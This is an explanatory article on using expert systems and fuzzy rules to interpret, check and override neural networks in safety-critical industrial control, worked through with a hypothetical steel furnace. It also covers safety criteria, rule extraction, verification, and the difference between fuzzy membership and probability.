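# Expert systems and fuzzy logic as supervisors of neural networks: how the hybrid works and what it does for safety

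## What does it mean to put a rule-based supervisor over a neural network?

A rule-based supervisor for a neural network is a layer of explicit if-then rules between the network and whatever its output would affect. The network turns a raw signal, such as a camera image, into an estimate or a class. The rules translate that result into terms an operator can use, test whether it is plausible, and can block it. Engineers have built such hybrids since the late 1980s. They combine two very different forms of knowledge, one that the network learns from examples and one that people write by hand as a rule base (the full set of if-then rules).

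In an imaginary steel-melting furnace, a camera films the melt through a window, and a neural network estimates the melt's temperature from the image. Without a supervisor, the estimate would go straight to the controller that sets the fuel valve. If the estimate were 100 °C too low, the controller would add fuel to a melt that was already too hot.

### What the network learns

A neural network consists of many simple units, called nodes or neurons, and the connections between them. Each connection has a strength, its weight. A neuron multiplies every incoming value by the weight of the connection it arrives on, adds up the products, and passes the sum *a* through a nonlinear function, typically the S-shaped sigmoid

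s(a) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a)),

which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose the values 0.5 and 0.8 reach a neuron over connections with weights 2 and −1. The sum is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, and the neuron's output is about 0.55. In the furnace network the first neurons receive the brightness of the pixels, later neurons receive the outputs of earlier ones, and the last one delivers a number that stands for a temperature.

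In *Neural Networks in Control Systems*, Antsaklis (1990) describes learning as adjusting the weights step by step, typically to minimise some objective function, and then storing the best values. For the furnace, engineers would collect several thousand images, each paired with the melt temperature a probe measured at the same moment. The objective *E* is the sum of the squared differences between the network's estimates and the probe readings. For each weight *w*, the training program calculates how *E* would change if *w* increased slightly, then moves *w* a small step in the opposite direction: w ← w − η·∂E/∂w, where η sets the size of the step. After enough passes through the images, the errors are small.

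The network also copes with images it has never received before. Yen (1990) points out in *Using Fuzzy Logic to Integrate Neural Networks and Knowledge-based Systems* that an input resembling the training examples yields an output close to the trained ones, even when the data are noisy or incomplete. If smoke hides a corner of the melt, the estimate probably moves by a few degrees.

The network's learned knowledge is stored in its weights, and nobody can read it by inspecting them. An image of 100 by 100 pixels feeding 50 neurons requires 500,000 weights in the first layer alone. No single weight stands for "white-hot" or "smoke". Each contributes to every estimate, and a second training run from a different starting point may produce equally good estimates with quite different weights. Yen lists among the main weaknesses of networks that users cannot easily understand the internal representation,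 which makes it hard to explain a given output. To find out what the furnace network does with a cracked window, an engineer has to feed it a picture of one, and the result holds only for that picture.

### Rules, sharp and fuzzy

An expert system is a program that draws conclusions by applying written if-then rules to stored facts. Its strength comes from chaining, in which the conclusion of one rule serves as a condition of the next. Two rules for the furnace might read:

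- IF the melt is above 1,550 °C AND the fuel valve is more than 80% open, THEN the melt is overheating.
- IF the melt is overheating, THEN reduce the fuel.

Given the facts "1,560 °C" and "valve 85% open", the program concludes that the melt is overheating, stores this as a new fact, and uses it to conclude that the fuel should be reduced. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, an account of the early medical expert system MYCIN, calls this reasoning from data to conclusions "forward chaining". MYCIN worked mainly by backward chaining, which starts with a possible conclusion, looks for rules that would establish it, and then looks for the facts those rules need. Forward chaining suits a supervisor better for most purposes because readings keep arriving whether or not anyone has asked a question.

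An operator who disagrees with the fuel cut can trace it to the line that mentions 80% and argue with whoever wrote it, which no one can do with half a million weights. But rules cover only the situations their writers foresaw. *AI in control systems engineering* (Linkens, 1990) lists the "brittleness" of many rule-based systems and the labour of getting knowledge out of experts among the field's open problems. Sharp thresholds are another difficulty. At 1,549 °C the overheating rule does not apply at all and at 1,551 °C it applies in full, though no furnace operator would treat the two melts differently.

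Fuzzy sets soften that edge. Zadeh (1965), in *Fuzzy Sets*, defined a fuzzy set by a function that assigns to every object a grade of membership between 0 and 1. An ordinary set allows only the two end values. Zadeh's own example is the class of numbers "much greater than 1", in which 5 might have membership 0.01, 10 might have 0.2, and 100 might have 0.95. The figures are subjective, but once someone has fixed them they are perfectly precise. For the furnace, let the fuzzy set HIGH have membership 0 at 1,500 °C and below, 1 at 1,600 °C and above, and rise in a straight line between:

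HIGH(T) = (T − 1,500) / 100 for T from 1,500 to 1,600.

A melt at 1,560 °C is then HIGH to degree 0.6.

Zadeh combined fuzzy sets by taking the smaller membership for "and", the larger for "or", and one minus the membership for "not". If the temperature is HIGH to degree 0.6 and the oxygen reading is LOW to degree 0.3, then "temperature HIGH and oxygen LOW" holds to degree 0.3, "temperature HIGH or oxygen LOW" to degree 0.6, and "temperature not HIGH" to degree 0.4. A fuzzy rule acts in proportion to the degree to which its condition is met, so it cuts fuel less when the condition is met to degree 0.6 than when it is met fully.

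The 0.6 measures how well the word HIGH fits a temperature of 1,560 °C, even when that temperature is known exactly. It is not a probability. Zadeh insisted that the notion is "completely nonstatistical in nature", and the combination rules support this. "HIGH and not HIGH" at 1,560 °C comes to 0.4, the smaller of 0.6 and 0.4, whereas the probability that a melt both is and is not above 1,550 °C is zero. Membership also doesn't measure whether the temperature itself is right. If the network has misread the image and the melt is really at 1,650 °C, 0.6 is still the correct membership for the network's reading, which is 90 °C too low.

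Zadeh also showed how to turn degrees of membership back into decisions, using two cut-offs. Above the upper cut-off an object counts as a member, below the lower one it does not, and in between its status is indeterminate. With cut-offs at 0.8 and 0.2, the melt at 1,560 °C falls in the middle band, where a designer might prefer to have the system call an operator.

### The supervisor's place and its three jobs

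In the furnace, a sensor (the camera) sends images to the network module, a trained network with one bounded job, which here is estimating temperature from an image. The supervisor receives that estimate along with readings that the network never gets, such as those from a thermocouple in the furnace wall and the position of the fuel valve. The supervisor then sends its output to an actuator, here the valve, or to a human operator's screen. The route through the operator has been important in practice. According to *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, networks in safety-critical systems had been used only in advisory roles because nobody had produced a convincing safety argument for more.

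A wrapper is a supervisor that every output must pass through before it takes effect. Other supervisors don't intercept outputs and only inspect them periodically. This takes less computing time, but a bad output can take effect before the next inspection.

The supervisor interprets the network's estimates, checks them, and overrides those that fail the check. To interpret an estimate of 1,560 °C, it converts the number to "HIGH to degree 0.6" and combines that with other facts into a statement about the melt. Yen's architecture, in which fuzzy rules interpret and monitor neural network modules, is an early worked-out design for this. The supervisor also checks whether each estimate is reliable enough to use in its reasoning. Many tonnes of steel cannot warm by 180 °C between two camera frames, so if the estimate jumps from 1,380 to 1,560 °C, at least one of the two values is wrong. When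 an estimate fails the check, the supervisor withholds it and either hands the valve to a simpler, well-understood fallback controller that uses only the thermocouple, or brings the furnace to a safe state by cutting the fuel.

A system can do one of these jobs without the others, which makes a large difference to safety. Suppose dust dims the lens and the network reports 1,420 °C for a melt at 1,600 °C. A supervisor that only interprets this reading classifies the melt as not HIGH and opens the fuel valve. Any operator can follow the rules behind that decision, but they start from a wrong temperature. A supervisor that also compares the reading with a thermocouple detects the disagreement and sounds an alarm, but the valve still opens. To keep it closed, the supervisor must also be able to override the network.

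### Hybrids that do not supervise

Many systems combine rules with neural networks without this kind of supervision. In a neuro-fuzzy network, the rules are part of the network. One layer of neurons computes the memberships, another applies the rules, and a last one turns the result into a number. Training can then move the point where HIGH begins from 1,500 to 1,537 °C because this reduces the errors on the training images. The change may well improve control of the furnace, but the rules are now learned from the same images as the rest of the network, so they no longer provide an independent standard for judging its output.

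*Integration of Perception and Reasoning in Fast Neural Modules* (Fritz, 1989) describes both separate and merged designs. In the separate design, neural nets "front-end" an expert system, which queries them for the facts its rules need, just as it would query a user or a database. Only the networks learn, though engineers can extract what a network has learned as new rules for the expert system. The merged design mixes rules and sensor data in a single network.

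Fritz chose the mixed design and tested it on a hypothetical satellite that has to turn away from micrometeorites. The model was a fuzzy cognitive map, a single layer of neurons in which each connection has a weight between −1 and 1. The weight is positive if one thing increases another and negative if it decreases it. Some neurons stood for patches of the satellite's skin, and others for concepts such as the camera lens, the receiving antenna, the solar cells and the availability of power. Fritz wrote the rules directly into the weights between concepts. For example, if one sign counts twice as much as another towards a conclusion, their connections get the weights 0.66 and 0.33. Fritz then kept those weights fixed and used simulated impacts concentrated on particular areas to train the rest of the map to link patches of skin to the structures they belong to. In the test, a single impact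 near the camera pushed the camera neuron just over its threshold, and the attached rule fired and activated the response neuron. The map was back at rest within about a hundred time steps.

Fritz was attracted by the prospect of a small dedicated chip that would respond within nanoseconds, and expected the neurons' fault tolerance to make up for incomplete or contradictory rules. In the tests, when a concept neuron came on too early or stayed on too long, the map became oversensitive to every rule that involved it. When the neuron came on too late, the relevant rule did not fire. The remedy was to adjust the rules or the rate at which activity decays. Fritz acknowledged that the trial was small and left open how larger systems would behave.

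That difficulty matters a lot to a designer who wants supervision, because whether a rule fires in such a map depends on the timing and strength of the same activity that carries the sensor data. A disturbance in the data can therefore also disable the rule that should have caught it. Front-ending keeps the rules separate from the network's activity, which makes supervision possible but doesn't guarantee it. In the arrangement Fritz describes, the expert system treats a network's answer like a user's, as a fact to reason from. On the furnace, such an expert system might have fifty rules about what to do at each temperature and none about when to disregard the camera. It would be wired just like a supervised system, and someone would have to read the rules to tell the two apart.

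### Where supervision by rules came from

Control engineers used rules to run machinery well before neural networks reached their field. Linkens traces fuzzy control to 1975, when Assilian and Mamdani used fuzzy logic to reproduce a human operator's behaviour on a steam plant. It was then applied to cement kilns, which are hard to model mathematically but which experienced operators run well by hand. Blue Circle Industries turned the operators' practice into rules of the form "if this temperature is slightly high and oxygen is moderately low, make a moderate cut in the fuel", and its system was credited with fuel savings of 4%. Linkens calls this direct expert control, because the rules themselves control the plant, and distinguishes it from supervisory expert control, where the rules oversee a conventional numerical algorithm that does the controlling.

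The need for oversight came from adaptive controllers, which re-estimate a model of the process while running and adjust their settings to match. They work well until the assumptions behind their equations fail. When a process holds steady, for instance, its data don't show how it responds to changes, and a controller that keeps adapting can drift to bad settings. Engineers therefore surrounded the algorithms with heuristic logic known as a safety net or safety jacket. Årzén (1988), in *An Architecture for Expert System Based Feedback Control*, observed that this logic was often much larger than the algorithms it protected, and that its designers relied mainly on intuition, experience and simulation. Åström, Anton and Årzén (1986), in *Expert Control*, had proposed replacing it with an expert system, which would keep the rules together and separate from the numerical code.

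Årzén built such a system on a VAX 11/780 minicomputer. The numerical algorithms and the expert system ran as separate processes, and the algorithms had priority so that slow reasoning could never delay the control signal. Some of the algorithms served as feature extractors, which monitored the measurements and sent the rules a message only when something significant had happened. In steady operation the expert system stayed idle. In a first prototype, the controller sampled the process once a second, and the rules took two to three samples to respond to a message. That is fast enough for retuning a controller but too slow for vetoing individual commands, because two or three more would have gone out before the response came. A supervisor of this design therefore could not have served as a wrapper.

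Later designs gave the rules more direct power. Ewers, Bordeneuve-Guibé and colleagues (1996), in *Expert Supervision of Conventional Control Systems*, placed a fuzzy supervisor outside an existing controller, where it could select or retune the controller, change its target, correct or limit its command, and in extreme conditions overwrite the command. One example was the anti-skid brake of an Airbus, which aimed at a fixed wheel slip of 12% (slip is the relative difference between the speed of the aircraft and that of the wheel). On some runways that target lies beyond the point of best grip, and the wheels lock repeatedly. In a simulated landing on a wet runway, the supervisor responded to a locked wheel by dropping the target to 5% and then raising it slowly towards the best value. The demand for supervision continued as adaptive controllers matured. Hägglund and Åström (2000), in *Supervision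 of adaptive control algorithms*, still held that an adaptive controller needs supervisory functions to work well in industry, including functions that prevent it from adapting while its signals are saturated.

Like an adaptive controller, a neural network gets its settings from data, and those settings are good only for conditions like those the data covered. An experiment by Handelman, Lane and Gelfand, which Antsaklis summarises, applied the older idea to networks almost unchanged. A rule-based system first used rules alone to find how to make a two-link robot arm swing as if at a tennis ball. It then trained a neural network to produce the swing, kept evaluating the network's performance, and retrained it when changed conditions required it. The supervisor could already perform the task without the network, which is rarely the case when the input is a camera image.

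## Why not let the network decide on its own?

The case for placing written rules above a neural network is an argument in four steps:

1. Networks are useful for tasks that nobody can specify, such as recognising a pattern.
2. If nobody can specify a task, nobody can verify a network against the specification.
3. People can nevertheless state many of the hazards as rules.
4. The rules should therefore have authority over the network.

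In the steel furnace, nobody can specify which patterns of pixels mean 1,560 °C, so nobody can prove that the network recognises them. But anyone who knows the furnace can write the rule "do not add fuel above 1,550 °C", and a few lines of code can enforce it. This argument for a supervisor works less well for some other hazards, and engineers have also looked for ways to make the network safe without one.

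### Tasks without a specification

In *Practical Assessment of Neural Network Applications*, Nabney, Paven and colleagues compare two ways of modelling a marine engine. A conventional programmer derives equations from the physics and writes software to solve them, in principle without touching an engine. A network developer collects data from a running engine and trains a general model to reproduce the relationships in the data. Nobody can tell in advance how precise that model will be, so the project has to start without a precise functional specification. Nabney and colleagues, who worked with the safety assessors of Lloyd's Register, concluded that networks are best kept for problems where an efficient algorithm is impossible or impractical, such as understanding speech and reading handwriting.

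A patent application of 3 August 1990, *Neural network/expert system process control system and method*, used a similar observation to divide the work of controlling chemical plants between networks and expert systems. In the US text, the inventors recommend networks for results that vary continuously or are determined in ways that are poorly understood, and expert systems for well-understood problems with yes/no answers. They say it is hard to measure, for example, how evenly carpet fibre accepts dye. A network can predict such a property from readings the plant already has, and an expert system can then decide whether to change the control settings.

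The inventors divided the work to improve products, not safety. Their patent allows three ways to connect the parts. In the first, the network's prediction goes to the controller, and the expert system corrects the control actions using sensor or laboratory data. In the second, the prediction goes only to the expert system, and the controller uses sensor or laboratory data. In the third, the prediction goes to both, so a wrong prediction causes errors in the control actions and may also cause errors in the expert system's corrections. The patent therefore gives much more support to the claim that rules and networks are good at different things than to the claim that the rules should make the final decision.

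### Why good test results are not enough

Developers who cannot verify a network can still test it. In *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, Zeshan Kurd and Tim Kelly complained that most work on the safety of networks went no further than testing. For example, some developers train several different networks for the same task and combine their outputs. This reduces the error on a test set, but nobody can determine what function each network performs. For highly critical uses, Kurd and Kelly wanted arguments based on analysis as well as tests.

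A test score is an average, so it doesn't show what the network's errors have in common. If the furnace network is within 5 °C on 99% of the test images, the remaining 1% might be scattered at random, or they might all show an overheating melt.

Questar, one of the two applications that Nabney and colleagues assessed, had this kind of weakness. It helps clinicians diagnose sleep disorders by estimating wakefulness every second from a recording of brain activity. It analyses a night in 10 seconds, whereas a person needs about an hour. The assessors called the testing "commendably thorough". The developers had compared the system with manual analyses on 7,200 samples and run diagnostic tests under clinical conditions. But Questar tended to classify unfamiliar data as wakefulness, and the working system had no check for such data. Nobody had analysed how a different type of recorder would affect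 the results or asked clinicians how serious each kind of misclassification would be.

Nabney and colleagues were more optimistic about statistical evidence than Kurd and Kelly. They accepted that any assessment must be statistical because people can hardly interpret a network's weights, but they thought this might even be an advantage, since safety cases usually set a limit on the probability of failure. They also pointed out that conventional engineering is less exact than it looks. An engineer can prove that a linear controller is stable for a linear model of a plant, but the real plant never matches the model exactly, so practical designs leave large margins.

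This is a fair reply, but it takes many tests to show that an error rate is low. A network with a true error rate of *p* has a (1 − p)^n chance of making no errors in *n* independent tests, and that chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/n. A perfect score on 7,200 independent samples would therefore support, with 95% confidence, an error rate below about 1 in 2,400. At one estimate per second, that still allows an error every 40 minutes on average. The calculation also assumes that the test data resemble the data in use, which the assessors doubted in Questar's case.

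Kurd and Kelly proposed four criteria that a network should meet before it takes on a safety-critical role:

- The network performs the intended function correctly, or at least a stated part of it.
- Its behaviour is predictable and repeatable, so that new learning does not spoil responses that were right before.
- It tolerates faulty inputs, for example by detecting and suppressing them.
- It does not create hazardous outputs, even when the input is bad.

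The demand for correctness brings back the original problem, because "correct" means agreement with a target function, and nobody has written one for furnace images. Kurd and Kelly's solution was to accept a network that performs only part of the function, provided that its developers have found and dealt with all the hazards in that part. A simple limit on the output is not enough to enforce the ban on hazardous outputs, because it blocks only impossible values. It would have allowed the 1,420 °C that the network reported through a dusty lens, which is an ordinary temperature.

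Kurd and Kelly cited a 2001 review by Lisboa for the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), *Industrial use of safety-related artificial neural networks*, for the range of existing uses, all of which were advisory. By 2019, networks were no longer limited to advice. In *Potential Methods to Enhance Safety within Neural Network Based Systems*, Hessami and Sutherland named autonomous vehicles and automated process control as areas where networks were taking part in safety-critical decisions and acting in real time. They wrote that the prevailing view was still that nobody could prove such systems acceptably safe.

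More recent evidence supports this. *British agency report looks at AI in safety and health*, in Safety+Health, says the HSE has gathered about 250 cases of AI in the industries it regulates, including the control of robots, machinery and industrial processes. The survey dates from May 2025 and relies on companies' own reports, as Whittaker notes in *How is AI used in the Health and Safety Executive's regulated sectors*. "AI" covers more than neural networks, and a system that controls a machine may still have a rule or an operator above it. But regulators have moved from asking whether to allow AI to asking how. NCC Group's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for the UK's nuclear regulator, considers how regulation could safely enable AI in operations affecting nuclear material.

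### Making the network itself checkable

Rule extraction aims to make a neural network readable by translating it into rules. There are two main approaches. Decompositional methods examine the individual neurons and weights and try to express what each contributes. Pedagogical methods feed the network many inputs and look for rules that reproduce its outputs. Kurd and Kelly thought that only decompositional methods could support a claim of correctness, because pedagogical methods still treat the network as a black box.

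For the furnace, a pedagogical method might produce the rule "IF more than 60% of the image is white, THEN the melt is above 1,550 °C". Suppose this rule matches the network's output on 98% of images. An engineer can criticise the rule, but the network will be running the furnace, and its behaviour on the other 2% is as obscure as before. Adding rules improves the match but eventually makes the list too long for anyone to read. If a short list matched the network exactly, the engineer could replace the network with the list. Extraction is therefore useful for finding mistakes, such as a network that responds to the reflection of a lamp, but it is a weak basis for trusting a network to control the fuel valve.

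Kurd and Kelly (2007), in *Using fuzzy self-organising maps for safety critical systems*, instead built the limits into the network. They started with the fuzzy self-organising map, a network that represents its knowledge as fuzzy rules, and added constraints derived from a hazard analysis. They called the result a "safety critical artificial neural network".

A small example shows how such constraints can work. Imagine a fuzzy network that sets the fuel valve from a thermocouple reading, using two rules:

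- IF the temperature is LOW, THEN open the valve to 90%.
- IF the temperature is HIGH, THEN open the valve to 20%.

The network's output is the average of the two settings, weighted by membership. At 1,560 °C the temperature is HIGH to degree 0.6 and LOW to degree 0.4, so the valve opens to 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 90 = 48%. Training may adjust both settings, but the designer limits the one for HIGH to between 10% and 30% and the one for LOW to between 70% and 95%. Whatever the network learns, the valve cannot open beyond 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 95 = 56% at 1,560 °C, or beyond 30% at 1,600 °C and above. The same calculation proves a limit for every temperature that holds through all future learning, which testing could not do. The design also avoids a weakness of ordinary neuro-fuzzy networks, in which training can change the rules that were supposed to limit the network.

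*Developing artificial neural networks for safety critical systems* (Kurd, Kelly and Austin, 2007) describes how a team would build a network of this general type. Experts first write down the rules they know, and an algorithm converts them into an initial network. Training refines the rules and adds new ones. Between rounds of training, safety engineers extract the rules again and correct any that could cause a hazard, either by hand or by training on new examples. Once the rules are acceptable, the network may continue to learn in service, but only within fixed bounds. *Using Safety Critical Artificial Neural Networks in Gas Turbine Aero-Engine Control* (Kurd and Kelly, 2005) applies the approach to a simulated jet engine, where its appeal is that the controller can adapt as the engine wears.

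In a later paper on the jet engine, *Establishing a Framework for Dynamic Risk Management in 'Intelligent' Aero-Engine Control*, Kurd, Kelly and colleagues conceded that safety engineers cannot practically work out such bounds for controllers with multiple inputs. The number of rules suggests why. With five fuzzy sets per input, a full set has 25 rules for two inputs and 15,625 for six. A camera image supplies thousands of inputs, so this method cannot replace a supervisor over the furnace's image network.

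The other limitation is that the bounds stay fixed when circumstances change. In a surge, violent pulsations in the airflow can cut a jet engine's thrust or destroy the engine. In an example from Kurd and colleagues, the normal objectives are a surge margin of 6.6% and a turbine blade temperature of 813 °C. If the aircraft needs maximum thrust to avoid a collision, the objectives become a margin of 1% and a temperature of 1,730 °C. A controller that enforces the normal limits would protect the engine but might lose the aircraft. Moving the limits from the network to a separate supervisor would not help, because the supervisor would have the same wrong numbers. Kurd and colleagues proposed that the system should reassess its risks and revise its own limits in flight. That requires an accurate model of the engine and reliable sensors, and each revision could introduce new hazards.

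Formal verification leaves the network as it is and tries to prove statements about it mathematically. For example, the neuron from the previous section has weights 2 and −1 and inputs 0.5 and 0.8. If each input may be off by up to 0.1, the smallest possible sum is 2 × 0.4 − 0.9 = −0.1 and the largest is 2 × 0.6 − 0.7 = 0.5. Because the sigmoid always rises, these two calculations are enough to prove that the output lies between 0.475 and 0.622 for all of the infinitely many inputs in that range.

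A program can repeat this for every neuron, layer by layer. The calculated ranges usually become wider than the real ones, because the program combines worst cases that cannot occur together. Exact methods avoid this by dividing the problem into cases. A common kind of neuron outputs zero when its sum is negative and the sum itself when it is positive, so each additional neuron of this kind can double the number of cases. Better algorithms and faster computers make it possible to check larger networks exactly.

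They do not remove another limit, which is that someone must still supply the statement to prove. An engineer can ask whether changing every pixel of a given image by up to 2% could ever shift the temperature estimate by more than 10 °C. That question is precise, and a proof that it could not would be useful. But the engineer mainly wants to know whether the network reports a high temperature for every image of an overheated melt. Nobody can define that set of images except by giving examples, which is why a network was used. Verification is therefore a serious alternative to the supervisor when the inputs are a few physical quantities with known meanings. For images, it can prove that the network's estimates are steady around particular examples, but not that they are right.

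### The case for end-to-end learning

Some engineers object to the hand-written layer. They favor end-to-end learning, in which a single network learns the whole task, from raw signal to final command. They argue that hand-written stages discard information and so limit performance.

In the furnace example, the camera produces 10,000 pixels, but the rules receive only one number, the temperature estimate. The image might also show smoke, a crust of slag or an uneven flame, and a skilled operator would adjust the fuel for any of these. A controller with access to the image can always compute the temperature estimate and work from that. The best possible controller with the image is therefore at least as good as the best one with only the estimate, and often better.

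*Computer neural network process control system* proposed this in 1990, in a companion application filed on the same day as the one that combined networks with expert systems. Its network learns from a human operator's adjustments and then removes the need for the operator in real-time control. *Computer neural network supervisory process control system and method*, which describes a related system, states that nobody can build an expert system without first completely understanding the task. A network can learn from operators' actions even when they can't explain what they do, which is often the case.

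The mathematical argument, however, concerns the best possible controller, which training may not find. A competent operator rarely lets the melt overheat, so the training data for a network that copies one contain very few examples of what to do when it does. The network is therefore trained least on the situations where mistakes do the most harm. The rule against adding fuel above 1,550 °C does not depend on training examples.

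The objection also applies mainly to supervisors that translate the network's output before anything else can use it. A wrapper can let the network use all of its input. An end-to-end network could take in the whole image and propose a valve setting, and the wrapper would intervene only if the proposal added fuel while the thermocouple read above 1,550 °C. When the wrapper doesn't intervene, the system performs exactly as well as the network alone. The drawback is that the rule may be wrong when the network is right, for example if the thermocouple has drifted and reads 40 °C too high. The plant then loses some production, which the designer accepts in exchange for protection when the network is wrong.

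### Hazards that only perception can recognise

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that people can state the hazards as rules. Often they can state a rule easily but cannot supply the facts needed to apply it.

Suppose a crane loads scrap metal into the furnace. If the scrap contains water or ice, the melt can turn it to steam almost instantly and throw out molten steel, so the obvious rule is IF the scrap is wet, THEN do not load it. But someone or something has to look at the scrap to judge whether it is wet, whereas a thermocouple measures temperature directly. If another camera and neural network make that judgement, the rule depends on exactly the kind of judgement it was supposed to control. When the network fails to recognise ice, the condition evaluates as false and the crane loads the scrap, even if the rule is flawless and the rule engine works perfectly. A self-driving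 car's rule against hitting pedestrians has the same difficulty.

Designers can sometimes make such a hazard measurable, for example with a moisture sensor on the conveyor, if one works reliably on rusty, tangled metal. They can also choose a cruder rule that doesn't require detecting the ice, such as rejecting all scrap that has been outdoors in the past day. This rejects the icy loads but also many dry ones, so the plant manager may soon want the rule removed. A second network with a different camera helps only insofar as it fails on different loads from the first, and two networks trained on similar pictures may both miss ice under a layer of rust.

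Some hazards are missing from the rules because nobody has thought of them. Kurd and colleagues distinguish "unexpected" conditions from "unknown" ones. An overheated turbine blade is unexpected, since regular maintenance should prevent it, but an analyst can foresee it and write a rule. Their proposal for revising limits in flight covers only unexpected conditions. A network may still respond sensibly to an unknown condition, for which no rule has been written, but nobody can count on it.

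Whether the rules should have authority over the network depends on the hazard. The rules need data that do not come from the network, and they need a safe response. An overheating melt meets both conditions, because the thermocouple is independent of the camera and cutting the fuel ruins at most a batch of steel. A jet engine on a collision course fails the second condition, because reducing thrust is the dangerous choice. With wet scrap, holding back the load is safe, but without a moisture sensor the rules have no independent data to trigger that response.

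## How does the supervisor interpret what the network reports?

Rules can handle the hazard of an overheating melt, but only if their inputs are in the right form. The furnace network outputs a temperature of 1,560 °C, while the rules use categories such as HIGH and NORMAL.

### A network as a condition in a rule

In Yen's architecture, a neural network can serve as one of the conditions of a fuzzy rule, because a network that classifies its input does much the same job as a condition, which tests whether something is the case. The network returns a number from 0 to 1 for how well the condition holds. Most early hybrids instead tried to merge networks and rules at the level of data. Yen thought this was the wrong place to join them, because a network spreads a concept over many numbers while a rule-based program stores it as a symbol.

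Yen's example is a hypothetical system for tracking submarines. Hydrophones pick up the noise of propellers and shafts, and a network sorts the signals by likely source. One rule, taken from an earlier ocean surveillance program called HASP, says roughly this:

- IF a source faded out in the NEAR PAST, AND a similar source started up at another frequency, AND the two are CLOSE together, THEN the possibility that they are the same source is MEDIUM.

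The words in capitals are fuzzy sets. New hydrophone data activate the network, and the rule combines the network's result with other facts, such as why the first source disappeared. Yen calls this data-driven use.

A rule can also activate a network to answer a question. Another HASP rule applies when a Rose-class vessel has been reported nearby and the hydrophones have picked up a source that probably belongs to one. The system then infers that other sources typical of the class should be present and runs the networks that can check for them. On the furnace, a slow network that inspects the lining could stay off until a rule indicated possible damage.

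The rule system needs information about which network can answer which question, so Yen's architecture keeps a symbolic record of each network. For example, the record for a network that rates a submarine's hostility lists its inputs (location, speed, direction and depth), its output, whether its training is complete, and how well it did on its last run. The record also gives the network's cumulative reliability, 0.9, and the lowest acceptable value, 0.7. Separate rules monitor this reliability.

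The system can also reason from these records. Suppose a definition says that a noise-sensitive network may produce spurious recognitions if two of its stored examples differ by fewer than two pixels. If a network of a noise-sensitive type has two examples that differ by one pixel, the system classifies it as suspect, even though nobody entered that in its record. Yen outlined all this as a design and reported no tests.

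### From a number to a word

The simplest way to turn a number into a symbol is to divide its range into named regions. *Neural Computing for Numeric-to-Symbolic Conversion in Control Systems* (Passino, Sartori and Antsaklis, 1989) does this for the level in a water tank, using five regions from empty to full. The controller then needs only a five-line table: open the fill valve when the tank is empty, low or normal, and close it when the tank is high or full. In simulation, the level settled into alternating between normal and high, as intended. The paper uses the same method to build aircraft alarms from combinations such as "load factor in the upper warning band and elevator in the lower one".

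The conversion discards the exact value. Passino and colleagues accepted this loss in exchange for a simpler description. They did not specify how many regions a designer should use, since that depends on the plant, the controller and the purpose. On the furnace, a single threshold at 1,570 °C would produce no warning at 1,560 °C, even if the pressure were rising. It would also produce no warning for a melt at 1,574 °C if the network read 5 °C too low, because the reported temperature would be 1,569 °C.

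Fuzzy rules keep more of the information. On the furnace, let NORMAL fall from 1 at 1,500 °C to 0 at 1,600 °C, as HIGH rises. A melt at 1,560 °C is then HIGH to degree 0.6 and NORMAL to degree 0.4. Suppose a gauge indicates that the furnace pressure is RISING to degree 0.5. Two rules turn this into a level of concern from 0 to 100:

- Rule 1: IF the temperature is HIGH AND the pressure is RISING, THEN concern is 100.
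- Rule 2: IF the temperature is NORMAL, THEN concern is 0.

Rule 1 fires at 0.5, the smaller of 0.6 and 0.5. Rule 2 fires at 0.4. As in the fuzzy network that set the fuel valve, the result is an average weighted by these degrees:

concern = (0.5 × 100 + 0.4 × 0) / (0.5 + 0.4) = 50 / 0.9 ≈ 56.

The encyclopedia article *Fuzzy Logic* gives two reasons why controllers that work this way are popular. They behave smoothly because they usually blend several rules, and their rules are easy for people to read and so to improve by trial and error. The smoothness shows between 1,569 and 1,571 °C, where concern rises from 62 to 63 while the sharp threshold goes from no warning to a full alarm. Someone still has to choose the level of concern at which the alarm sounds, which is also a sharp threshold, but it applies to a number that reflects pressure as well as temperature.

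Dividing by the total firing strength can hide how weakly the rules fired. At 1,600 °C, NORMAL reaches 0 and only rule 1 can fire, so concern is 100 even if the pressure is RISING only to degree 0.01. If the pressure is steady, neither rule fires and the formula divides zero by zero. This rule base needs at least one more rule, for a very hot melt at steady pressure. Displaying the total firing strength, here 0.9, would also help an operator tell a firm conclusion from one that rests on a barely active rule.

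### A score, a probability and a membership

Yen suggested that the hostility network might return a degree such as 0.7. This could mean that the submarine is fairly hostile or that it is probably hostile, and the right response may differ. The furnace has the same problem if a second network module examines the images for signs of a cooling-water leak and returns 0.8. Three different quantities can have that value:

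- A *score* is whatever the output neuron produces. Training pushes it towards 1 for images with a leak and towards 0 for the others, but 0.8 has no further meaning by itself.
- A *probability* describes how often something is true. If 4 out of 1,000 images with a score of 0.8 come from a leaking furnace, the probability of a leak is 0.004.
- A *membership* describes how well a word fits a known fact. If a flow meter measures the leak at 8 litres a minute, the leak might be LARGE to degree 0.8.

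A network's score can be useful without being a probability, because the supervisor's thresholds can be fitted to the scores themselves. Pham and Oztemel (1993), in *Combining multi-layer perceptrons with heuristics for reliable control chart pattern classification*, sorted plots of factory measurements into six patterns, such as trends and cycles. They added the scores of two networks and a rule-based module and compared the sums with thresholds found by experiment. On 1,002 new patterns, the modules alone were right in 94.8% to 95.3% of cases, and the combination in 97.7%. The combination reached 98.2% when the two networks learned from different data.

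Whether a rule treats the network's output as a probability or as a degree of membership in a fuzzy set matters a great deal. Suppose the network reports a 0.5 probability that a furnace is leaking. The furnace either leaks or it doesn't, but if the supervisor reads the number as a leak of degree 0.5, a fuzzy rule may cut the power by half. Halving the power is too little if there is a leak and unnecessary if there is none.

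Degrees of truth are sometimes confused with degrees of belief. In a 1994 magazine debate, *The Paradoxical Success of Fuzzy Logic* (Elkan, Berenji and colleagues), deSilva and Attikiouzel gave an example of where this leads. A plane has crashed and nobody knows whether a certain passenger survived. If "alive" is true to degree 0.5, then so is "dead", and so is "both alive and dead", because fuzzy logic gives an "and" statement the smaller of its parts' values. DeSilva and Attikiouzel blamed fuzzy logic and recommended probability theory. In the same debate, Dubois, Prade and Smets insisted on separating partial truth from uncertainty. Partial truth belongs to gradual properties such as "tall", even when the information is complete, whereas the passenger's survival is simply unknown. On their view, the mistake was to represent ignorance as a degree of truth. *Possibility theory, probability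 theory and multiple-valued logics* traces the long controversy over fuzzy logic to the same confusion.

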